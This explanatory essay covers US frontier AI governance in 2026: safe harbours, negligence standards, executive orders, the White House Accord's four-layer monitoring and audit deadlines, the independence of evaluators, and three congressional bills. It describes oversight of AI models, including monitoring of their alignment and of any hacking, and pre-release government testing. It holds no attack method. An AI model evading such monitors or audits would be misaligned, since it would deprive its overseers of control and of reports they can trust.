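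A safe harbour is politically attractive because it costs the state little and offers companies protection from lawsuits in return for following a standard. Its value to the public depends on that standard. In the chemical industry, outside certification of management systems had no discernible effect on emissions. An AI company could also document its risk management well and still accept too much risk, so legislatures that offer safe harbours should ask for test results as well as documentation.

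### Standards in negligence suits

Voluntary standards can influence a lawsuit even in a state with no AI law. Fryc quotes an American court that called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative" of what reasonable care requires. Another court held that advisory guidelines are admissible in negligence cases but not conclusive. If a hospital's AI system misses a dangerous drug interaction, the patient's lawyer could ask why the developer didn't do the testing that NIST recommends.

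Most states also let courts consider industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective. A company that followed those standards may find it easier to argue against punitive damages, but compliance is not a complete defence. In cases involving carmakers and a tyre manufacturer, courts did not excuse companies that resisted safer designs because of their cost, failed to warn of a known risk or knowingly endangered people.

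Fryc concludes that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements". That is plausible, but the two negligence rulings quoted involved a school district and a cruise line. They show how courts could use an AI standard but don't settle how much weight it deserves.

### From the 2023 commitments to Executive Order 14409

The federal government started with voluntary commitments, which seven AI companies accepted at the White House in July 2023. They covered matters such as security and outside testing. Other companies joined later, but the companies' public disclosures left much of their compliance unverified.

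That October President Biden went further with Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". The computing threshold outlasted the order because state legislators borrowed it.

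The new administration also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law with light requirements that would override them.

Anthropic's Mythos model made officials more concerned about safety. In April 2026 the company restricted access to Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring proof that such models were safe before release. But Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, made the review voluntary. As Liu explains, the order asks companies to give the government an unreleased model for testing up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners, and it expressly rules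 out compulsory licensing.

The government also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its testers may find serious dangers, but under the order they cannot stop a release. Outsiders had difficulty judging even the voluntary process. In September, campaigners complained in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework behind the review was still secret.

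Although the order was voluntary, Washington still had power over AI companies. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. It could act quickly because it already had the legal authority. Liu suggests that government contracts could put similar pressure on companies to adopt safety practices, as they had for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

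### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which have both published safety frameworks, did not sign.

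Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of checks in the accord:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
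4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

This resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts, except that financial auditors work under law and professional rules, and regulators can punish them, whereas the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories, however, acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

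Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notice of incidents. But at its first meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules that would make the warning enforceable.

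The accord had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
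| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

No official can fine a company for missing any of these dates. The auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before the standards are settled.

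The dates are still useful because journalists and investors can easily check whether a company has named an auditor, though they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

### Who qualifies as an auditor

The accord does not define independence or say how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to examine only a few minor controls, or might have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Schellman sells AI audits and would probably gain from accreditation rules, but the accord does leave these points open.

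People who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked at AI companies or know people who do. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR, which helped investigate the attack, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier AI companies.

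Evaluators have proposed rules of their own. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. They also asked that each company use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

Anthropic similarly requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator is Accenture, a consultancy that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients adopt Claude. Accenture is too large to depend much on Anthropic, but it could still fail the forum's stricter condition on other business.

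Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's detailed standard is itself too weak. It covers evaluators' current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company, or to be invited back, has a reason to be lenient. The standard also allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

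Strict rules on past employment would exclude many of the few people with the right skills, so disclosure and a waiting period before moving between AI companies and auditors may be more practical. A completely independent auditor could still approve a dangerous model if the test was poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that even well-designed tests often fail to measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

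### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would replace pledges with law. None had passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September, and the last row adds the legislation that he outlined two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026):

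| Proposal | Regulator | Power to block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | New body in the Commerce Department | Government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New body in the Commerce Department | Developers of advanced models would need approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
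| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | New body in the Commerce Department | Government could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws survive |
| Amodei's plan | Federal government | Government could block risky training | Not a central element |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's control over medical devices, because a developer would have to persuade the government before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to decide that a model was dangerous without a binding federal standard to measure it against, which could make a refusal harder to defend in court. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long time when companies release new models every few months.

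Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. State law may be as difficult an issue as the safety rules, because the White House wants a federal law that overrides state laws, while all three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

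### The dispute over regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at their competitors' expense. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, but a company with $10 billion only 0.05%. Compulsory audits could therefore protect the biggest developers from smaller rivals, even if the same rules applied to everyone.

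A law can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic, since the government could block its training runs and the waiting period would slow its research. The simplest version of the accusation therefore fits his plan poorly. His motives could still be self-interested, because a leading company might accept a delay if its rivals had to wait too.

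Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, and California offers better evidence of that. Industry opposed SB 1047, and SB 53 passed without the audits, shutdown duty and large fines that would have cost the biggest developers most. The accord, the White House's preferred alternative, is open to the same objection because its six signatories meet to set safety standards for themselves, write their own minimum controls and choose their own auditors.
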